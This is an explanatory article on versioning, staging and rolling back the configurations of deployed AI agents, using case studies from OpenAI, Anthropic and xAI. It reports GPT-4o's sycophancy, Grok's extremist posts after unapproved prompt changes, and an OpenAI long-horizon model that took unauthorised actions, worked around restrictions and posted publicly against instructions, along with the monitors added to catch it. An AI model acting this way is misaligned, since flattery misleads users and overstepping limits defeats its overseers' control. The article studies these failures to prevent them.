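# Staged, reversible updates to the configurations of deployed AI agents

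## What changes when a deployed AI agent is updated?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a generative AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out through other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and test code, search the web and edit business databases. The term has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, noted in a submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Anthropic wrote that what agents have in common is that they "can determine what actions to take and then take them". NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the submission answered, instead describes an agent system by its parts, with at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software"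 that equips the model with tools.

The description by parts is the useful one for anyone maintaining an agent, because the parts change. An agent is deployed once it does real work for users. From then on, its operator, the company or team that runs it, keeps making updates: rewording its instructions, connecting new tools, adjusting its permissions and moving it to newer models. Programmers have long managed updates to ordinary software with version control, database transactions and gradual releases. Much of this also works for agents, but some of it doesn't, mostly because an agent acts on the world while it runs and because nobody wrote its central part, the model, line by line.

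### The parts an operator can set

A hypothetical online shop runs a refund agent that handles 20,000 sessions a day. A session is one continuous piece of work that begins with a customer's request, and it is "in flight" until it ends. Within a session, the agent works in a loop. Control code assembles a text from the shop's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored notes on the customer, and the conversation so far. From this text, the model generates either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as an order lookup. The control code checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

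Everything in this loop that the operator can set belongs to the agent's configuration. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, gives it a compact notation:

I = (M, P, 𝓜, T, C, G)

The preprint by Lonkar, an independent researcher, proposes a procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution for deciding which of an agent's self-generated changes to keep. Its statistical test has been tried only in simulation, but the notation suits any agent. The letter I stands for the incumbent, the configuration now in service. A candidate is a proposed configuration that has not yet replaced the incumbent. The preprint adds an index, so I_j is the incumbent just before the operator assesses candidate number j. The six letters inside the brackets stand for the following.

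- M is the model. Its core is a set of weights, the numbers that training produced, and a snapshot is one fixed release of them. M also covers settings that travel with the model. In Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the manual for a service that hosts agents, these include a speed and an effort level, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers.
- P is the prompt and policy configuration, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. The refund agent's instructions state who qualifies for a refund and when to call in an employee.
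- 𝓜, a script letter that is easy to confuse with the model's M, is persistent memory: what the agent keeps from one session to the next, such as a note that a customer prefers store credit.
- T is the set of tools. The refund agent has one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds. Each comes with a description of the inputs it requires, and the model has to supply them in the right form.
- C is the orchestration logic, or control code: the ordinary software that runs the loop. Engineers also call it the harness.
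- G is the set of governance constraints, chiefly permissions. Lonkar's examples include limits on data access, ceilings on resource use and requirements for human approval. The shop might let the agent pay small refunds alone and send large ones to an employee. In Anthropic's service, the permission policy of the standard toolset is to allow every call until the operator sets another.

Sources list different components. Anthropic's manual defines an agent as a "reusable, versioned configuration" that bundles a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions), tools and skills (packaged know-how for particular kinds of work). A version is one fixed, identified state of the configuration, and the service issues a new version number whenever an update changes something. *Agent Configuration*, the reference page for Docker's agent software, has fields for the model, the instructions, sub-agents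 and sets of tools. *Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which prompts, agents, tools, environments and memory each have their own version history.

A list's omissions matter more than how it divides the rest. Anthropic's list has no field for the control code. Anthropic runs that code itself and, according to its *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, revises it as the models change, so a customer can hold every field constant and still get a different C. Remote tools raise a similar problem. Anthropic warned in its submission to NIST that whoever hosts a remote tool can change the tool's behaviour after the operator has approved it, whereas a locally installed tool stays pinned to a version that the user can inspect. Both cases can cause configuration drift, a difference between the approved configuration and the one running, without the operator changing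 anything.

### Different behaviour from the same weights

The weights determine how the model turns a text into an output, but not which text it receives or what happens to the output afterwards. If the operator edits P, 𝓜 or T, the model receives a different text. If the operator edits G, the same request for a €300 refund may lead to a payment, a refusal or a question to an employee. Editing C can change either the text or what happens to the output. Five of the six components, and the settings inside M, can therefore change what the agent does while the weights stay the same.

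In spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a wave of complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to three changes. The first lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. The second contained a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had sat idle for over an hour. The third added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. In Lonkar's notation, the first change belongs to the settings in M, the second to C and the third to P. Anthropic reports that its inference layer, the machinery that runs the models, was unaffected. The company had some interest in clearing its models, but its account dates each change and quotes the system prompt line in full.

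The same mechanism can improve an agent. LinkedIn runs a customer-support agent whose prompts, retrieval of help articles and use of tools can all be changed through configuration, without retraining the underlying model. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week experiment that randomly assigned users to the old agent or a revised one. The revised agent resolved 42.7% of product questions without a human, compared with 33.7% for the old agent, and 66.6% of cancellation requests, compared with 61.9%. The samples of live traffic were large, but the company was testing its own product, and the revised agent combined several changes, so the effect of each is unknown. A smaller offline test kept the base model fixed and varied only the prompt, but its evidence is thin. After two rounds of automated search, the best prompt sorted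 22 of 30 support requests correctly, compared with 20 of 30 for the best prompt at the start.

Components also depend on one another, so it is hard to predict an update's effect from its size. Anthropic had added resets to its control code to work around one model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer behaved that way, so the resets only added overhead. A single edit can also change a second setting. Under the update rules in Anthropic's manual, if an operator switches models without restating the effort level, it is set to the new model's default, whatever it was before.

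Wang and colleagues list hallucinations, stale guidance and broken tool use among the regressions that small upstream changes can cause at LinkedIn. A regression is something the incumbent did acceptably and the candidate does worse. An agent can regress in one respect while improving in most others, and an average score can hide this.

### Configuration, state and external effects

An update replaces an agent's configuration but does not remove its state or external effects. State is what accumulates while the agent works, such as the history of an open conversation, a half-finished plan, or notes on customers. External effects are the agent's "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", in NIST's words. In separate questions, NIST asks how to patch or update an agent and how far practitioners have got with undoing an agent's unwanted actions.

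| | In the refund agent | What changes it | After a return to the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model snapshot, instructions, tool definitions, refund limits | The operator's updates | The earlier settings apply again |
| State | Open conversations, notes on customers | Every session | Stays as it is unless the operator also restores or repairs it |
| External effects | Refunds paid, emails sent | The agent's completed actions | Stay; the shop can at most offset them |

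Lonkar's 𝓜 includes persistent memory in the configuration, but most of what it holds comes from the agent's work, not from the operator. It is useful to separate the rules for memory (what the agent may store, for how long, and who can see it), which are configuration, from the stored entries, which are state. The distinction matters in practice because an entry can outlast the version of the agent that wrote it. Anthropic describes how an agent may save a mistaken inference and still treat it as settled long after the original source has gone. Suppose the refund agent wrongly notes that a customer has abused the returns policy. If the shop restores last week's instructions, the agent will still refuse that customer because the note remains in memory.

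LinkedIn's designers avoided much of this by keeping state small. According to Wang and colleagues, their agent carries only a short context for the current task from one session to the next. Longer-lived knowledge enters only as a versioned item that has passed an evaluation, so it becomes configuration rather than state. The drawback is that the agent learns nothing about a customer until a person or process promotes the lesson to a versioned item.

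No such design exists for external effects. Zhang and colleagues state that restoring an earlier version under their protocol covers only the internal state the system captured and cannot undo completed actions. Lonkar acknowledges the same limit on rollback. Neither work shows a recovery in practice. The worked cases in *Autogenesis* cover accepted updates, not the repair of a bad one, and Lonkar did not test a working agent.

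### Staged, auditable, reversible

An update is staged if the candidate reaches real work in steps, each of which limits the harm it can do and has a preset condition for moving to the next. It is auditable if a protected record shows what changed, who or what changed it, on what evidence, and what followed, so that an outsider can trace an action back to the configuration behind it. To reverse an update, the operator needs a rollback, which puts an earlier configuration back into service, and a way to restore or repair the state. Effects that nobody can erase need a compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as reclaiming a wrong refund. Most updates are reversible in only some of these respects.

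Safe operation depends on all this for two reasons. First, a test result holds only for the configuration that was tested. If the shop evaluates a candidate on Monday and edits one sentence of its prompt on Tuesday, Monday's scores are for a different configuration from the one customers will use. Lonkar would bar a candidate from changing itself during its trial period for the same reason. Second, no test covers everything that customers will ask, so some harmful changes will get through, and the operator will then need a known earlier configuration to return to. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the same two reasons for version management in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers. They add that for agents, the baseline that maintainers can recover may include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as code.

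### Version 8 of the refund agent

The shop currently runs version 7, and its engineers propose version 8, with three changes. They reword one line of the prompt, move to a newer snapshot of the model, and add a required field to the refund tool, which then rejects any call that leaves the field empty. If version 7 is (M, P, 𝓜, T, C, G), then version 8 is (M′, P′, 𝓜, T′, C, G), with the memory, control code and permissions unchanged. The shop is imaginary, but its workload is plausible. LinkedIn counted about 6,300 product-question conversations a day in its experiment, roughly a third of the shop's 20,000 sessions.

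None of the three changes looks dangerous by itself, but a mixture of old and new parts can fail. Each part can be in its old or new form, which gives eight possible configurations. Only two of these have version numbers (7 and 8). The other six can arise by accident if the parts do not switch at the same moment. For example, a session might begin under version 7, with the old description of the refund tool in its text, and then call the new tool without the required field. The call would fail, although either version alone might have handled the customer correctly.

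A fault in version 8 itself would be harder to spot. If it affected one session in a thousand, it would reach about 20 customers a day. The shop would have to find those 20 sessions among 20,000, then work out whether the prompt, the tool, the model or some combination had caused the fault.

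## What went wrong in the best-documented update failures?

Version 8 of the refund agent is invented, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all had to explain updates that went wrong in 2025 and 2026. This section relies mainly on their own accounts, which outsiders can hardly check because the companies hold the logs and the earlier versions. Each company also had a reputation to protect. Journalists and users add dates and symptoms, and contradict the companies on a few points. Two of the products, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, are chatbots more than agents, and they did harm mostly through what they wrote. Their operators still update them as they would an agent, by changing weights, prompts and control code.

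### OpenAI, April 2025: the sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to a new version of its GPT-4o model on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, trying to please people even when that made it disingenuous. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

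The update changed the model's weights through further training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually before the company combined them in one model. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so this explanation is an informed guess.

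The candidate passed most of its checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions before release, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users while the rest kept the incumbent, and the users who got the candidate seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had not built a release test for it. It chose to launch based on the positive test results, despite the testers' unease.

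The A/B test had a flaw that more participants would not have fixed. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained this model partly to earn good ratings. A good score could therefore reflect the fault that the test needed to detect. OpenAI does not give this explanation itself, but it concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

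Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the human testers. That's a fair reading, though it is easier to reach in hindsight. The testers' complaint was vague, and OpenAI does not report how often testers feel the same unease about updates that turn out fine, so it is hard to know how many good updates a testers' veto would block.

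After two days of watching early use and user feedback, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The full reversal came about four days after the full release. Until the rollback finished, users had the faulty weights with an emergency prompt, a combination that OpenAI does not claim to have evaluated. Training had blended all the changes into one set of weights, so the company had no quick way to remove only the ratings signal and had to withdraw the whole update.

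Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some candidate versions before launch. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

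### Anthropic, March to April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's account of the decline in its coding agent covers three changes with separate causes. None of them altered any weights.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days live | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
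| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic chose the lower effort setting deliberately, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company knew about the loss before release but misjudged how much users would mind it. A message in the product explained the change, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team at first defended medium effort on Hacker News as "a sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the decision on April 7.

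The deletion bug came from an attempt to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes follow-up requests cheaper, but the cache expires when a session sits idle. To make resuming an idle session cheaper, engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, but the bug made the deletion repeat. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was deleted. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, and Anthropic believes this led to seemingly unrelated complaints from other users that their usage limits were draining too fast.

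The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by Anthropic's own employees. It failed only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One involved message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public build. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not, but a test on one known bug is weak evidence of how many others either model would catch.

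Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task required more. Anthropic found no regressions in weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Users of the new model got new weights and a new prompt on the same day, so they could not tell which had caused a problem. During its investigation, Anthropic ran ablations on a broader set of evaluations than before, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the difference. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic deleted the instruction.

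Anthropic does not name that evaluation, and outside estimates of the damage are no easier to interpret. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, claimed his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because Anthropic measured the effect of one instruction on one test, whereas Kennedy's team tracked defects, security issues and completed tasks in its own work.

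#### Why the signals blurred together

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but did not publish its explanation until April 23. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its employees' use nor its evaluations reproduced the faults. The changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

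At least one of the three faults was active on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20, although only the effort change and the deletion bug overlapped, from March 26 to April 7. Anyone who checked whether Claude Code had recovered after a fix would often have encountered another fault.

Users who tried to find the cause lacked the records they needed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first, and she linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that the update affected only the display. Saved transcripts would therefore lack reasoning that the model had done.

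He pointed instead to the lower effort setting and the February 9 switch to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. Anthropic's later account leaves out the February switch. Laurenzo had estimated that the depth of reasoning fell by about 67% by late February, before any of the three faults that Anthropic acknowledged. Either her measure was unreliable, as Cherny suggested, or the three faults don't explain the whole decline. A record of which configuration handled each session would have helped settle this.

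According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later defended some of the changes as improvements. Anthropic rejected the accusation that it had not been transparent.

Anthropic has since promised controls that match the faults fairly closely. More employees will use the exact public build. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and the company has built tools to make such changes easier to review and audit. An instruction written for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a broader set of tests, a gradual release and a "soak period", a wait for problems to surface before the release goes further. Outsiders have little means of checking these promises. InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that the word limits were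 still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, but the only evidence is the user's own description.

### xAI, 2025: prompts that nobody had approved

Grok answers questions in public posts on X, so a faulty answer has an external effect as soon as it is posted. In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

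A more serious case followed on May 14. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI admitted that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review of prompt changes. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the company did not reveal who was responsible.

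The fault lay in who could deploy a prompt. Better tests would not have stopped this change if it could bypass them. If one employee can deploy a prompt without a second person's approval, that employee can skip review. xAI promised additional checks to close this gap and said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on each change. It also planned a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

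Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to the control code that prepares Grok's input brought back a set of old instructions. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. Employees noticed the replies the next morning and used ablations to find the responsible lines. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, deleted the old instructions, and brought it back.

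An independent report, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), points to a different change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The timing favours xAI's explanation, since the worst posts appeared on July 8, hours after the code update, but the new instruction may have contributed.

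If xAI is right, publishing the prompt could not have prevented the episode, because configuration drift had occurred: the control code added text that was not in the public file. Reviewers would have had to inspect the complete prompt after the control code assembled it.

In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, lawmakers asked which of the checks promised in May xAI had introduced, and whether its evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied to a separate letter from members of the House. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that the company had not altered the model's parameters, Jewish Insider reported. She also said that xAI conducts extensive evaluations before any update. If so, the July update either bypassed those evaluations or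 passed them, and her quoted remarks do not make clear which.

Publishing Grok's instructions made later repairs easier to follow. In mid-July, Willison (2025) could link to the exact edits in which xAI told Grok to form its own analysis instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another edit, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and it later added three words to that instruction.

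### OpenAI, 2026: access withdrawn and partly restored

In its 2026 case, OpenAI caught the problem before releasing the model. It had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods and had given a limited group inside the company monitored access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that in some long runs, the model took actions its users had not authorised and worked around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI's evaluations had missed this, partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. They also assessed actions individually, and each action could seem acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

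OpenAI paused access. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations and trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews each session in full and can pause it until the user has looked at it. To test the monitor, engineers replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were of low severity. The company then restored limited access. It gave no dates for the pause, but wrote on July 20 that access had resumed several weeks earlier and that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

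The replay is modest evidence because OpenAI gives no counts and acknowledges that the model does not always repeat the same misbehaviour when engineers recreate a situation. The company had also built the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the test is a better measure of whether they catch familiar failures than new kinds. The pause also did not undo everything the model had done. In one case the model had posted a result publicly against instructions, and although OpenAI soon withdrew the post, other people had already used the result in their own work.

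### Stage, measurement or approval?

| Change | Main thing missing | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Measurement: no test for sycophancy | A/B test, expert testers |
| Claude Code effort setting | Stage: no gradual release | Tests that had shown the loss |
| Claude Code deletion bug | Measurement: tests missed the fault in idle sessions | Code reviews, several kinds of test |
| Claude Code word limits | Measurement: evaluations too narrow | Weeks of internal testing |
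| Grok, February and May | Approval: one person could change the prompt | A review process, bypassed in May |
| Grok, July | Approval: nobody approved the text that the code brought back | Evaluations, by xAI's account |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Measurement: tests suited to shorter tasks | Limited, monitored use |

Some of these entries are debatable. The effort setting is under "stage" only by inference from the gradual releases Anthropic promised afterwards. It could also count as an error of judgement, since the company had the relevant measurement and drew the wrong conclusion. The deletion bug could also go under "stage", because too few employees were using the exact build that customers had.

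OpenAI's two cases make the most useful comparison. In both, evaluations missed the fault and the candidate went to a small group first. In 2025 the company looked at the group's ratings and overall patterns of use, which favoured the candidate, and released it to everyone. In 2026 the company could see what the model was doing in individual sessions, and it stopped the deployment. A small first stage limits the number of people harmed, but it prevents a bad release only if someone can see the fault during that stage.

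Detecting the problem also took longer than reversing the update wherever the companies give enough dates to compare the two. OpenAI watched the new GPT-4o for two days, then took about a day to restore the old one. Anthropic removed the word limits as soon as it measured their harmful effect, but it had been investigating complaints since early March. An earlier warning could have saved weeks in these cases, compared with the hours or a day that a faster rollback would have saved.

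All these faults were also obvious enough that people complained or employees noticed, which is partly why the companies published explanations. The refund agent's fault affects only 20 customers a day out of 20,000, so it might never attract that kind of attention.

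## How can every change be recorded so that it can be traced and restored?

During the Claude Code complaints, users could tell that the agent had changed, but they had no record of which configuration had handled each session. An operator has to start keeping such records before anything goes wrong, because it can't reconstruct a prompt that someone has overwritten. Programmers worked out how to keep such records for ordinary software about two decades ago. For agents, most of the evidence is documentation and advice from companies that sell agent platforms, which describes what their products do but not how well the methods work in practice.

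### From single files to a live version

Good records start with immutable versions, which nobody can alter once they exist. If an engineer changes one line of the refund agent's prompt, the shop stores the result as a new version and keeps the old one unchanged. If versions could be edited, "prompt 12" could refer to different texts on different days.

A version number alone does not guarantee that two copies are the same, because people can attach the same number to different things. *Nix* (Dolstra, de Jonge and Visser, 2004), which describes a system for installing software, gives the example of glibc-2.3.2, a library that many Linux programs need. Red Hat and SuSE both shipped a package with that name, but each had applied its own patches, so even the source code differed. A program that required glibc-2.3.2 might get either package.

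The remedy is to compute the identifier from the content. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string. The same input always produces the same string, and if the function is sound, nobody can in practice find another input that produces it. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, names everything it stores this way. The name of a file containing "version 1" begins with 83baae61, and the name of one containing "version 2" begins with 1f7a7a47, although only one character differs. Anyone who has the file can check that it is the right one by recomputing the hash.

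Nix hashes everything that goes into building a component, including the options chosen and the other components it depends on. This guards against dependencies that people overlook. One program in the paper uses a database library if the build machine has it, and then fails on any machine that lacks the library. An agent can likewise depend on a remote tool or a default setting without anyone noticing.

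Separate hashes do not show which files belong together. Git records this in a "tree", which lists each file's name and the hash of its content. The tree has its own hash, which changes when any file in it changes. The equivalent for an agent is a manifest, which lists the exact version of every component in one configuration.

The last piece is a pointer to the live manifest. Nix keeps each installed set of programs as a numbered "generation", and a link named "current" points to one of them. To upgrade from generation 42 to 43, Nix builds the new set beside the old one and then switches the link in a single step, so programs never find a mixture of the two. To go back, Nix switches the link to 42 again, which is quick because it doesn't have to rebuild anything. An agent's operator can move a pointer just as easily, though sessions already in progress complicate the switch.

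It helps to keep a second pointer for the fallback version. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, part of Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, recommends marking one version as known to be good. The previous version may have gone live only an hour before the current one and never have proved stable.

### A manifest for the refund agent

The shop's manifests for versions 7 and 8 might look like this. The model names and the shortened hashes are invented.

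| Component | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | model-2026-02-10 | **model-2026-08-04** |
| Model settings and API version | 40be17 | 40be17 |
| Instructions | 9c41e0 | **d27b5a** |
| Memory rules | 51fa3c | 51fa3c |
| Order-lookup tool | 7706cd | 7706cd |
| Refund tool | e3981b | **0fa6d2** |
| Search index of help articles | b85c44 | b85c44 |
| Control code | 2d19f7 | 2d19f7 |
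| Permissions | c60a83 | c60a83 |
| **Hash of the whole manifest** | **a83f19** | **6e02d4** |

An engineer can see at a glance that three of the nine components differ. The software that computes the hash in the bottom row must always write the fields in the same order and format, or two identical configurations would get different hashes. The manifest records the rules for memory but not the notes on customers, which need their own history. Similarly, *Purely Functional System Configuration Management* describes how NixOS, an operating system built on Nix, stores only the static parts of the system, such as programs and configuration files, under hashed names.

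If the shop had versioned only its instructions, an engineer could respond to a fault in version 8 by restoring the old text, 9c41e0. But the new model and the new refund tool would stay in place, so the agent would run an untested mixture of the two versions. Other components can also change while the instructions stay the same. The team that writes the help articles might rebuild the search index overnight, causing the agent to quote different rules to customers, or a security administrator might lower the refund limit. The history of the instructions would then show no change on the day the agent's behaviour changed.

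Splitting records between several stores creates a milder form of the same problem. AWS advises customers to keep prompts in its prompt-management service and to keep tool permissions, decision boundaries and escalation thresholds in a separate versioned store. Even if both histories are complete, someone who restores an old prompt has to guess which permissions went with it unless a manifest links the two.

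The operator also needs its own copy of the records. OpenAI used to let customers store prompts on its servers as reusable objects. On June 3, 2026, it announced that it would shut the feature down on November 30 and told customers to move the prompts into their own application code. It set the same date for closing its evaluation dashboard. A customer whose audit records only linked to results on the dashboard would have had to export them or lose the evidence for its past decisions.

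### Model names that move and models that disappear

A hosted model is the weakest entry in the manifest because the shop never receives the weights, so it cannot hash them and has to rely on the provider's name for them. Some names refer to one fixed snapshot, but others are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 24, 2026, announced an update to the alias chat-latest, warned that the snapshot behind it "will be regularly updated", and recommended other models for production use. An agent that calls such an alias can get a new model without any entry in its operator's records.

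A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that its aliases moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of release, and advised customers to use dated names in production. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left the date out of its fixed names too, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot even though claude-sonnet-4-5 was a movable alias. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but customers have to take its word for that.

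Pinning a snapshot works only while the provider offers it. OpenAI's deprecation page and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gave these terms in late 2026:

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | gpt-5-2025-08-07: notice on June 11, 2026, for shutdown on December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | gpt-image-2: notice on November 10, 2026, for shutdown on February 10, 2027 |
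| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | gpt-5.5-cyber-preview: notice on November 5, 2026, for shutdown on February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929: notice on September 30, 2026, retired on November 30, 2026 |

OpenAI reserves the right to shut models down sooner for safety or compliance reasons. When it shuts down a base model, the versions that customers have fine-tuned on their own data shut down too. Anthropic's dates do not apply on Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Anthropic's service, which set their own.

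A model's retirement can remove the rollback target just before it is needed. Suppose version 7's model is retired on Monday and the shop discovers on Tuesday that version 8 is faulty. The manifest still lists every part of version 7, but requests to its model return an error. The shop could run the old instructions and tools on a different model, but that combination would be a new, untested candidate.

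A provider can also stop supporting a setting. Anthropic removed three parameters that control the randomness of a model's output, including "temperature", from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. Requests to that version fail if they contain any of the three. The refund agent's manifest therefore records the API version alongside the settings.

OpenAI's list of models has an optional field for the shutdown date, so a small program can warn the shop when a model in any saved manifest is about to be shut down. Some customers may be able to keep using an OpenAI model after that date by buying dedicated capacity. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point, but customers can't roll back to one until it does.

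It is safer to test a fallback configuration on a model with a later retirement date while the old model still works. An operator that uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can keep and hash its own copy, but it has to run the model itself or pay someone to do so.

### What an audit record should hold

The manifest describes a configuration, and the audit record describes a change from one configuration to another. A Git commit already contains much of what is needed. It names the tree it saves, the previous commit, the author, the time and a short message with the reason. AWS would add a description of the change and a reference to its evaluation results. For an agent, a full record should hold:

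- the hashes of the manifests before and after the change;
- who or what proposed it, since this may be a program or the agent itself, and who approved it;
- the reason for it;
- the tests behind the decision, with their results and the hash of the manifest they tested;
- when the new version went live, and for what share of sessions;
- what followed, including complaints, incidents and any rollback.

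A rollback is also a change, so it should get its own log entry instead of erasing the entry for the failed update. *Prompt and Agent Configuration Management*, a guide from Kindo, which sells a platform for business agents, describes a log that lists each restore with the version it came from and the new version it produced.

A Git commit alone does not prove who made it, because Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on that person's own computer. An audit system should take the identity from the login that authorised the change.

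#### Chained hashes

Anyone who can edit a log can rewrite its history. To make this detectable, the software can include the hash of each entry in the next one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the text of entry n, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. If someone later alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches h₄₀. Every later hash depends on h₄₀, so the forger would have to recompute all of them. Git's history has the same structure, because each commit contains the hash of the one before it. Git's manual describes SHA-1, but researchers have since constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new log should use a stronger function such as SHA-256.

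A forger who controls the whole log can still recompute the chain from entry 40 onwards. The shop should therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as an auditor, whose copy would expose the rewriting. The chain does not protect against entries that were false when written or changes that nobody logged.

#### From an action back to a version

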